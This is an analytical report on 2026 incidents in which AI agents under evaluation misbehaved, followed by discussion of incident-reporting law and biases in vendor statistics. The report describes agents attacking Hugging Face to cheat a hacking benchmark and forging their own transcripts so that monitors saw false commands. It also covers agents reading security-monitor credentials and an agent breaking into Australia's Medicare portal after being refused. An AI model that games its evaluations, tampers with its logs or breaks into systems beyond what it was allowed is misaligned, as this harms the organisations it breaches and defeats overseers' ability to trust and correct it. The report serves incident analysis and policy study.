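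Agents usually looked for a way to cheat after OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. That range is higher than 22 per cent, possibly because OpenAI's version of the test contains a different selection of tasks.

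Agents can also face impossible tasks outside hacking tests. On 8 May, OpenAI asked an agent in training to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried and failed to break into the software store to get online. The task was ordinary office work, and customers often give deployed agents tasks with missing files or dead links. But this agent was also in training, so the case doesn't show how a customer's agent would react.

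### The answers or the scorer

The companies and the reviewers disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it believes the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July and repeated it in its August report. METR judges that the agents "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the test's automatic scorer worked.

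METR's explanation fits better with what the agents had already worked out. Within hours, they had learned how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how to get past this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

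Hugging Face inferred a motive partly from the files the agents opened. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. But an agent would open the same files whether it wanted answers or clues about scoring. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that a later edit to the public account replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

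METR could read what the agents wrote before they acted, which is better evidence of motive than a list of files. But METR is right to hedge its conclusion, because written reasoning can be misleading, the AI readers sometimes took the agents' side, and some agents did look for specific solutions or for credentials to share. With 700 agents, there was probably more than one motive.

### Transcripts that the agents altered

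The same belief about the scorer led agents to tamper with their own records. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the altered entries were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. OpenAI may be referring to other logs or other runs. METR's account deserves more weight on this point because it is more specific and includes examples.

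METR saw no transcript in which an agent successfully erased something, but it couldn't rule this out. On 19 July, agents regained administrator control of the store that held the message board, and agents also read credentials belonging to the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The copy of the board dates from the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, because they had little reason to.

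Hugging Face's platform logs and the agent logs it recovered provide an independent check on OpenAI's records, because an agent would have had to falsify records at both companies to make a false entry match.

### What old logs contained

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of records from past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Its report describes a case on 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, when agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a relay to the internet there. OpenAI found no evidence linking this case to the July attack. It had also reported on 28 July that agents used four accounts on four outside services during the July incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations.

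Searches of old records also revealed incidents at other companies. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), by Anadolu Agency, reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, and that a malicious software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. As at OpenAI, these agents were being tested, not used by customers. Meta and Google later confirmed incidents in their own tests.

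Anthropic disclosed the first of its breaches 91 to 120 days after it happened, depending on the date in April. That is far longer than the ten days OpenAI took from intrusion to announcement, but Hugging Face had already detected and publicly reported its own intruder, which gave OpenAI something to match. The 26 May case is a fairer comparison for OpenAI, whose August report came out 92 days later.

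The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. It also reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The cluster of disclosures in summer 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that agents suddenly became more dangerous in July. Some of the incidents were months old, and companies found them when they had a reason to look.

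A retrospective search also finds only records that match its terms and that the company has kept. OpenAI's search for the main message board's name would have missed any agent that communicated only through another channel, and METR found that agents had used several channels.

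## The Medicare portal case and how incidents are reported

When OpenAI searched its old records after the Hugging Face intrusion, it also found that one of its agents had opened non-public files in June 2026 on a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent ran on an unreleased model during an internal evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so no customer had deployed it. The case is a good test of incident reporting because the Australian government learned of the break-in only when OpenAI told it.

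### Eighty-three days

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline |
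| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review |
| 23 November | A minister releases almost 100 pages of emails and text messages |

Most of these dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on the released messages. Many accounts date the break-in to 18 June, because it was still 18 June in the United States. Counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days, but in either country's time the interval was 83:

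54 days until OpenAI documented the incident + 29 days until it sent the email = 83 days

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. It then turned to the Medicare portal. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a flaw that let it run instructions on the server.

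ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". At the hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the company's response "not good enough". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when Kwon was asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, he said staff saw the issue as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

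The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for about 35 hours. The agency then needed four more days to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline, and it rated the impact as low. A different address and a phone call would probably have saved only a day or two, whereas OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and then waited another 29.

OpenAI has since begun real-time monitoring of models in training, and Kwon said this allowed it to report a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Faster detection probably accounts for much of the improvement, though OpenAI had also decided by then to notify victims before it fully understood an incident.

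### OpenAI's records and the agency's

OpenAI told the agency in its email that the model had needed no account or password. The model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

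Services Australia had no alert of its own to compare with this account. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the email. The agency's testers independently confirmed that the flaw existed. On 18 September, its security team was still searching its logs to check that the agent had done nothing beyond what OpenAI described. That day, the minister received a submission stating that there was no evidence of access to personal information. This assurance may therefore have relied largely on OpenAI's records. A better reason to believe it is that researchers use the portal for aggregated statistics and it does not hold individual patients' data.

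Official accounts of what the agent did on the other websites are less consistent. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the agent's contact with three other sites "entirely normal". But the agent had tried to obtain non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site, before it turned to Medicare. Marles could be right that it obtained only public information there, but the failed attempt was hardly normal use.

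The government published the recommendations of its multi-agency review but not the findings, so the review has added little to the public record of the break-in. Albanese suggested that the findings were withheld for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news account.

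### The contents of an agent incident report

An ordinary breach report covers how an intruder got in, what data they reached, who was affected and how the organisation responded. OpenAI's email covers much of this, but it does not explain why an agent with a research task broke into a server. OpenAI would need to know that to prevent a repeat.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) proposes 17 elements that a report on an agent security incident should record. Two of the researchers compared agents with other AI systems and drew on the views of 23 experts. The paper mainly concerns agents that an attacker has compromised, but it notes that the same elements could describe incidents that the agent itself causes. The table below applies the main elements to the Medicare case.

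| Element | Public information | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the task | OpenAI, in an internal evaluation | The exact instructions |
| Agent identity | An unreleased OpenAI model | The model's name and version |
| Autonomy, as designed and as exercised | The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and carried on after refusals | Whether a person could have stopped it, or was watching |
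| Trust boundaries | The portal refused some requests | What OpenAI had forbidden the agent to do |
| Tools available and used | The agent could reach the internet and used the portal's public reporting interface | The full list of tools; each call, its arguments and its result |
| Effects on the server | It read program files and settings, listed files and wrote a test file | Which files; whether the test file remained |
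| Memory | None | Whether the agent saved the method for later use |
| Messages and reasoning | None | All of them |
| Other agents | None | Whether any took part, and what they exchanged |

Autonomy has two entries because designers may allow an agent more autonomy than it uses in a given session. If the design required a person to approve each command, and somebody approved this one, OpenAI would need to fix the approval process. If nobody was meant to approve commands, OpenAI would need to put stronger limits on the agent. The same distinction applies to tools, since only the log of calls shows which of the available tools the agent used.

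*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the possible causes of an incident into three types: system factors (how developers built the agent), contextual factors (what it encountered while working) and cognitive factors (how it interpreted the task). All three could apply here. OpenAI ran the agent without its usual safeguards, the portal had a flaw, and the agent may have mistaken a refusal for a technical obstacle. Or it may have understood the refusal and ignored it. The server would log the same commands in both cases, so an investigator needs the agent's written reasoning to distinguish them, and even that may not be reliable.

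Their paper recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and make them available to investigators. Pustozerova and colleagues add details that matter when an attacker may be involved, such as everything the agent read from and wrote to memory, and the chain of people and agents that passed the task along.

Their scheme is preliminary, and they leave open which elements should be mandatory. Some of it could also be dangerous if companies applied it carelessly. For example, it includes authentication tokens because they help establish which account made each call. Anyone who read a report containing a working token could use it to gain access, so the reporter should identify the token without copying it.

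A company can report only what it still has records of. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, which companies must keep for at least six months, but it doesn't specify which fields to log for tool calls, memory or delegation. Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare case, which OpenAI found after 54 days. But in October 2026, OpenAI was reviewing agent activity from as far back as November 2025, about 11 months earlier.

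### Deadlines and triggers

A reporting law has to specify who must report, to whom, how quickly, and after what kind of event. The table gives the main rules in the EU, California and New York.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
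| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay; the accompanying code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
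| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to a state office | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the data, to the data protection authority | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |

None of these laws clearly covered the Medicare case. Article 73 requires a report only when one of the listed harms occurs, so if an attacker compromises an agent without causing any of them, nobody has to report it, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

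Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which applies to companies such as OpenAI, comes closest to requiring a report. Its code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But this model was unreleased, the victim was in Australia and the damage was slight, so it's doubtful that OpenAI had to report the incident to the AI Office.

California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, such as a billion dollars of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nothing public suggests that the Medicare agent deceived OpenAI. New York's law, which was not yet in force, has a largely similar definition.

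Data protection law has a different gap. The GDPR puts the duty to notify on whoever is responsible for the data, and Australia's privacy law works in much the same way. In the Medicare case, Services Australia was responsible for the data, so even if the portal had contained patient records, such a law would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in during the 29 days when OpenAI knew about it and Services Australia didn't.

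If one of these deadlines had applied from 12 August, the report would have been due much sooner than 10 September.

| Deadline | Due date | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

Whether the law covers the event at all matters more than whether the deadline is three days or fifteen. The definition of discovery also matters, because a company that may first finish "validating and investigating the facts" can delay when the deadline starts to run. The GDPR deals with this by letting an organisation report what it knows and send the rest later. Kwon made a similar point at the hearing, saying it was better to inform people even with partial information.

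Australia is considering a broader trigger for reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from a small site that tracks such incidents, quotes the recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, so it would cover the Medicare case without proof of harm. The government says it accepts the recommendation, but this doesn't yet oblige anyone to report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the proposals set no rule or start date, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, a German news agency report, says a bill is expected early in 2027.

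A separate recommendation is to report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Tsipursky argues for this in *AI near misses* because Australia already reports them in aviation and healthcare. The agent's failed attempt at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare is a good example. If anyone had noticed it at the time, a report would have warned the operators of other government sites about an agent that kept looking for another way in. But near misses are probably far more common than break-ins, so a regulator would have to decide how persistent an agent must be before a refused request counts as a near miss.

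The report also has to reach people who can use it. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that AI incidents fit poorly into procedures for cyber incidents, which can bring in the wrong people. The Medicare break-in was clearly a cyber incident, and the agency's procedures got the portal offline. But when an adviser asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its security chief said no, because his team had focused on verification and repair. Patching the portal removes one flaw, but the institute would want to know whether the same model might do this elsewhere.

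### Voluntary disclosure

Since the laws cover so little, most public information about agents depends on what companies choose to publish. The AI Agent Index, a survey of public documentation for 30 deployed agents, found that 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published test data from third parties. Developers may have run tests they didn't publish, so these figures only measure disclosure. They also cover safety tests, which can show before release that an agent tends to work around refusals, and not incident reports, which document cases where a deployed agent did so.

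OpenAI has been more forthcoming since its agents attacked Hugging Face. By October, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. Anthropic told the same Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian government websites. The results of these searches don't allow a fair comparison of how the companies' agents behave, because the companies tested different models in different ways and each decided for itself what to look for.

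OpenAI also adopted its own timetable. In September, an adviser to the Australian minister cited news reports that the company would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI emailed the agency. A company that followed such a timetable without first contacting the victim would announce a flaw that was still open. Such a company therefore needs a separate, shorter deadline for notifying victims.

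### What incident databases count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event involving an AI system that led to harm. Its AI Incidents Monitor also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor uses software to find these events in news articles and groups articles about the same event, so it counts only events that journalists have reported. The Medicare break-in happened in June, but a monitor of this kind could not have found it before the prime minister announced it in late September. Most of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified will not appear in the monitor unless they or OpenAI disclose their cases publicly.

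The monitor's count can therefore rise because agents cause more harm, companies disclose more, or newspapers become more interested. All three probably happened in the summer of 2026.

Pustozerova and colleagues plot the monitor's total alongside incidents involving agents and conclude that agent incidents make up a large fraction of the total. But the agent incidents come from a separate list that someone else compiled. If that list includes events missing from the monitor, or splits events into incidents differently, the fraction could be badly wrong. The chart is better evidence of a rise in recorded agent incidents than of the share of incidents that agents cause.

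Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database for editors to review, so it can include cases that got little press. MITRE ATLAS catalogues methods of attacking AI systems and is more useful to a defender who wants to know how an attack works. None of these collections can easily fill in the missing entries in the Medicare table, because they rely mainly on public information, while the agent's instructions and reasoning are in OpenAI's records.

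### Confidential reports and public ones

Victims have good reasons to want confidentiality at first. A public report can lead other attackers to a flaw before the victim has fixed it, and may embarrass an organisation that did nothing unusual. It can also alert a suspect to a police investigation, though this matters less when the intruder is an agent under test and its owner has admitted the intrusion.

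Reporting duties can create risks. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a company only because the law would then force it to reveal confidential information in its report. They also warn that companies may under-report if they fear exposing trade secrets. Their favoured comparison is European aviation, which requires reporting, removes identifying details and takes a non-punitive approach to those who report. Australia's review similarly recommends that the government explore protections for AI developers who disclose incidents promptly.

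Removing names isn't always enough. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports in eight months and publishes the number for each of five sectors in each month:

40 / (5 × 8) = 1 report per entry, on average

Anyone who knows that a hospital shut down its website in June could probably guess which report was the hospital's. If the regulator combined the eight months, each sector's entry would average eight reports, but readers could no longer see whether attacks had increased.

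The argument for publishing incident reports is that people other than the victim and the regulator can use them. Hugging Face's public disclosure helped connect the July intrusion to OpenAI's agents. In the Medicare case, other organisations may run software with the same flaw, and they can't look for it without a technical description. Outside researchers also can't check OpenAI's account of the agent's behaviour, or judge whether the company's new safeguards address the cause, while the agent's instructions and reasoning remain private.

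These arguments apply at different times. A copycat could have attacked the portal until the agency took it offline at 6 pm on 15 September. Three days later, the agency's security chief still planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. That was reasonable for a few days while his team searched the logs and ministers prepared to inform the public. Those reasons for keeping the technical findings secret are much weaker in November, when both sides know about the flaw and no police investigation is under way. The government could publish how the agent got in, what it was told to do and how it reacted to each refusal, and still withhold details of any flaws that remain in other systems.

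## Biases in vendors' evidence

The Medicare break-in became public only because OpenAI had records of it, recognised it when searching them, and told the agency. Any vendor's count likewise includes only incidents that the vendor was able to see, detected, and decided to publish.

### From real incidents to a published count

If there are no false alarms and nobody counts an incident twice:

published count = incidents × share the vendor can see × share of those it detects × share of those it publishes

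The table applies this to two invented vendors.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents among its customers | 100 | 40 |
| Share it can see | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Share of those it detects | 60 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Share of those it publishes | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Published count | 3 | 18 |

100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3

40 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 18

Vendor B looks six times worse, although vendor A's customers suffered two and a half times as many incidents. The formula also shows that a change in the publication rate can create a false trend. If vendor A publishes half of its detected incidents next year instead of a tenth, its count will rise from 3 to 15 even if the number of attacks stays the same.

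### The direction of each bias

Security vendors sell mostly to organisations that can afford their products, so their records overrepresent large, wealthy ones. *A tale of two cybers* examines how this affected public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Of 629 reports by commercial firms, 82 (13 per cent) discussed threats to activists, journalists and others in civil society, and 22 (4 per cent) made those threats their main subject. Evidence on APT28, a group that investigators attribute to Russian military intelligence, suggests that these shares understate how often hackers target civil society. Civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets in one analysis of the group's phishing and 36 per cent in another, yet only two of 57 commercial reports on the group concentrated on such victims. Vendors probably also miss attacks on AI agents used by charities and small shops. The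 effect on attack rates is harder to predict, because large companies attract more attackers but also block more attacks.

False alarms from detection rules usually make a count of raw alerts too high, and attacks that the rules miss make a count of confirmed incidents too low. The results also depend on how an attack is defined. Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) studied DDoS attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. Their paper, *The Age of DDoScovery*, cites earlier work in which different definitions of an attack changed the set of targets by 15 to 45 per cent.

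When a vendor uses its own model to classify records, the classifier may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose outsiders plant 100 instructions, and the agent ignores 80 and follows 20. The classifier recognises 76 of the ignored instructions but only 8 of the others, because the wording that fooled the agent also fools the classifier. The vendor would then report 84 attacks and a success rate of about 10 per cent:

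8 / 84 ≈ 9.5 per cent

The true rate is 20 per cent. The vendor's estimate can also be too high, since Anthropic found that Claude tends to name a problem when asked for one. To find out whether overcounting or undercounting is the larger error, the vendor could have people label a random sample of the records.

When a vendor reports a count of incidents without a denominator, growth in its business usually looks like growth in risk. Hiesgen and colleagues reviewed 24 industry reports on DDoS attacks and found that the companies didn't relate attacks to overall traffic, so readers couldn't tell whether attacks had grown faster than the number of users. An unsuitable denominator can also mislead. Anthropic's study of tool calls gives most weight to the busiest agents, and Microsoft's Azure breakdown divides by the total number of attacks instead of by the amount of use.

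Vendors also choose which cases to write up, which makes attackers look more inventive than most of them are. In an interview for *A tale of two cybers*, a researcher at a threat intelligence firm said that a public report needs "something unique, something that hasn't been reported before". Anthropic openly selects its misuse cases this way. Firms also seem to prefer attackers their customers have heard of. Where commercial reports named a state behind attacks on civil society, 88 per cent of the attributions were to China, Russia or Iran. Independent research centres documented more operations by other governments than by those three, but they have their own bias because many of them set out to study threats to civil society.

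Commercial interest is the bias that readers suspect first, but its direction is hard to guess. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, quote an earlier judgement that security vendors and police have "a vested interest in under- or over-reporting". A security vendor gains customers when agents seem dangerous. For example, Darktrace's *When AI agents attack* takes an incident from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which no malicious program reached a victim, and explains how Darktrace's own platform might have shown it. (Those agents were under test, not in customers' hands.)

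A model vendor gains when customers and regulators believe that its agents are under control, but also when its model seems capable. Anthropic's claim that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying operation could both worry a regulator and impress a buyer. A platform vendor such as Microsoft, which sells both agents and the controls for them, can profit from enthusiasm about agents and from fear of them.

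A company's figure may be right even if the company has an interest in it. Hiesgen and colleagues found that some companies chose numbers to convince readers that attacks were increasing, and they suspect that marketing staff sometimes revise what technical staff write. Yet F5, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, reported 9.7 per cent fewer of them, and the network operator Arelion reported a "dramatic" reduction. Arelion credited an industry campaign against forged sender addresses, so the reduction also reflected well on the industry.

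### AgentMon's 210,000 anomalies a day

Codenotary, which sells an agent-monitoring product called AgentMon, announced in June 2026 that the product monitored more than 3 million of its customers' agent interactions a day. About 7 per cent of them, or 210,000 a day, triggered a detection. The company said most of the anomalies were unrelated to traditional malware or external attacks and came from "unsafe or unexpected AI behavior occurring inside legitimate enterprise workflows". The data come from customers' agents, so they are more relevant to deployed agents than laboratory test records are.

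Codenotary doesn't define an interaction, which could be a tool call, a prompt or a whole session. A detection can concern security, compliance or operations, and the company's list of observed risks includes leaked passwords and prompt injection attempts as well as repeated retries and excessive token use. An agent that keeps retrying a broken link may therefore count the same as one that sends a customer list to a stranger, and Codenotary gives no breakdown that would separate them.

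It gives no error rate either. If AgentMon wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless interactions, most of the detections would be false:

0.05 × 3,000,000 = 150,000 false detections a day

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, there would be about 30,000.

The claim that most anomalies came from legitimate workflows is probably true, but partly because AgentMon monitors agents at work inside companies, where nearly everything it finds will be part of some legitimate workflow. Prompt injection can also make an external attack look like an internal fault. If a planted email makes the shop's agent send out the customer list, the product might record only that the agent exceeded its limits during ordinary work. Unless somebody traced each anomaly to its cause, those that seem internal may include some external attacks.

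The press made the figure sound firmer. Codenotary wrote of "potentially unsafe or non-compliant" events, which became "risky AI agent actions" in the headline used by Salivio (2026), in *Codenotary flags 210,000 risky AI agent actions daily*. Techzine guessed, without new data, that the number had already reached a quarter of a million or soon would. Three weeks after the first article, Salivio (2026), in *Codenotary launches AgentMon 3 for AI agent security*, reported that the product covered more than 5 million interactions a day. At the same 7 per cent, detections would have risen to 350,000:

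0.07 × 5,000,000 = 350,000

That would be two-thirds more anomalies although no agent behaved any worse.

A security manager can reasonably infer that such a product would give her many alerts to sort, few of them about break-ins. The examples on Codenotary's website are consistent with this. The company advertises a version of AgentMon for $15 per device a month and illustrates it with four events, three about spending and one about a routine code change. To learn how dangerous agents are, the manager would need a breakdown of the 210,000 by type and a random sample of alerts checked by someone who doesn't sell the product.

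### Earlier measurements of security data

Researchers found similar problems in security statistics long before companies deployed agents. Florêncio and Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, examined surveys of losses from cybercrime. Such a survey might ask 1,000 people what they lost and scale the answers up to a population of 200 million, so that every dollar claimed adds $200,000 to the estimate. A single person who claims a loss of $50,000 then adds:

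$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

Honest answers don't offset an overstated loss, because nobody can report a loss below zero. If 2 per cent of people are victims, the estimate also depends on only 20 of the 1,000 respondents, and if losses are as unevenly spread as American wealth, about half the estimate will come from one person. The US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers from its 2006 identity theft survey that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total. Its estimates for 2004, 2006 and 2008 were $47 billion, $15.6 billion and $54 billion.

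Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should put any faith in the cybercrime loss surveys they examined. Their criticism also applies to surveys that ask companies what agent incidents cost them. Telemetry avoids invented answers, but one customer can still distort the average. Suppose 99 customers have 10 alerts each and one has a runaway agent that sets off 20,000. The average is about 210 alerts per customer, while the median is 10. Florêncio and Herley would discard an estimate published without a median or another measure of how concentrated the losses are, and the same rule would be useful for counts of agent anomalies.

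Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, tested how completely security vendors cover the attackers they claim to track. They studied two leading sellers of threat intelligence, which includes lists of indicators of compromise. Such companies charged about $100,000 to $650,000 a year and forbade customers to share the data. So one of the researchers became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both services, and analysed 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018 on its premises.

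Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups. On average, only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of the indicators for these groups appeared on both lists, depending on the type of indicator. The highest figure for any group was 21 per cent. The vendors' lists for five months of 2018 had 44 indicators in common, which made up 13 per cent of one list and 1.3 per cent of the other. On average, a shared indicator appeared on one list more than a month after the other.

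The low overlap suggests that each vendor missed much of what these groups did. However, the vendors may protect different customers or record different traces of the same attack, which could explain part of the low overlap. They also use their own names for hacking groups, and the researchers could match only about 30 per cent of the indicators to a common group. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) had found significant limits in a broad range of public and commercial lists.

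Buyers may not press vendors to do better. In 14 interviews with professionals who used paid threat intelligence, Bouwman and colleagues found that customers cared more about saving their analysts' time than about how many attacks a list missed.

Vendors that record attacks on agents have similarly partial views, and their lists may overlap even less, because an attacker can reword a planted instruction for free but has to pay for a new server. But a model vendor often has the full text of an attack, and it is easier to recognise two versions of the same instruction than to link two network addresses to the same attacker.

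### When only the vendor has records

Despite these biases, researchers often have no alternative to vendors' data. *A tale of two cybers* is highly critical of commercial reports but notes that they are by far the largest source of data on cyber conflict and often the only one. Most of the evidence about Stuxnet, malware that caused physical damage, came from such reports. The study found 629 reports by firms and only 71 by independent research centres. Independent data on agents is even scarcer, as the Medicare case showed.

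A biased count can also set a minimum. If vendor A's three published incidents are real, at least three incidents happened, even if the vendor missed others or chose not to publish them.

A field that relies on one kind of source may overlook what that source leaves out. Many scholars and policymakers did not expect Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, which targeted civil society. *A tale of two cybers* argues that their surprise reflects gaps in the commercial reports they relied on.

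### Correcting the count

Clear definitions and denominators are the easiest remedy, but they don't remove every bias. If the invented vendors A and B state what share of their detected incidents they publish, a reader can work out that A detected 30 and B detected 36. Vendor B will still wrongly look worse than A until both vendors also measure how many incidents they miss, for instance by planting test attacks.

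| Reader also knows | Estimate for vendor A | Estimate for vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the published count | 3 | 18 |
| The share published | 3 / 0.1 = 30 | 18 / 0.5 = 36 |
| The share detected | 30 / 0.6 = 50 | 36 / 0.9 = 40 |
| The share visible | 50 / 0.5 = 100 | 40 / 1 = 40 |

The last step assumes that customers whose records vendor A can't see suffer as many incidents as the rest. This is doubtful, because companies that forbid a vendor to keep their text probably have more worth stealing. The reader would also have to divide incidents by the number of agents to compare the risk to each vendor's customers.

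Outside researchers with access to a vendor's logs can check its classifications, but the vendor may choose which logs they see. METR, for example, had to rely on transcripts that OpenAI selected. Hiesgen and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require a company to open its logs. They gave Netscout and Akamai, two companies that protect customers from DDoS attacks, a list of targets that academic instruments had recorded. The companies compared the list with their private records and returned the results. Researchers studying agents could similarly give a model vendor 200 web pages with planted instructions and ask how many had appeared in prompts. They would still have to trust the vendor to do the comparison honestly. Employees of both companies were among the researchers in the DDoS study, which probably made the exchange easier but also made it less independent.

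Shared formats would let companies match their records, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that no standard yet exists for reporting security incidents that involve agents. Even identical methods won't give identical results if observers see different data. Hiesgen and colleagues applied the same detection algorithm to data from two network telescopes, which are blocks of unused internet addresses that receive stray traffic from attacks. One covered about 12 million addresses and the other about 500,000. After smoothing the data, the researchers found no statistically significant correlation between the two trends.

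Sharing evidence seems to add most when a threat is new. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large community that exchanged lists of malicious web domains. Existing abuse detection had already identified 58.4 per cent of the domains on the overall list but only 25.1 per cent of those related to COVID-19. Attacks on agents are also new, so vendors might gain a lot by pooling their evidence, although incidents are harder to compare than web domains.

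### Estimating unseen incidents from two lists

Two matched lists can also help estimate how many incidents neither vendor found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose vendor C lists 60 incidents, vendor D lists 50, and 15 appear on both lists. Vendor C therefore found 15 of vendor D's 50 incidents, or 30 per cent. If it found 30 per cent of all incidents too, its 60 incidents imply a total of:

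60 / 0.30 = 200

One vendor lists 60 incidents and the other lists 50, with 15 on both lists, so the usual estimate of the total is 60 × 50 / 15 = 200. Together, the vendors list 95 different incidents (60 + 50 − 15), which leaves about 105 that neither found.

The estimate requires that incidents on one vendor's list are no more likely than other incidents to be on the other vendor's list. This condition fails if both vendors mainly find the same sort of incident. In the next example, the lists have the same lengths and overlap, but there are really 400 incidents.

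| | Striking incidents | Quiet incidents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| On vendor C's list | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| On vendor D's list | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| On both lists | 14 | 1 | 15 |
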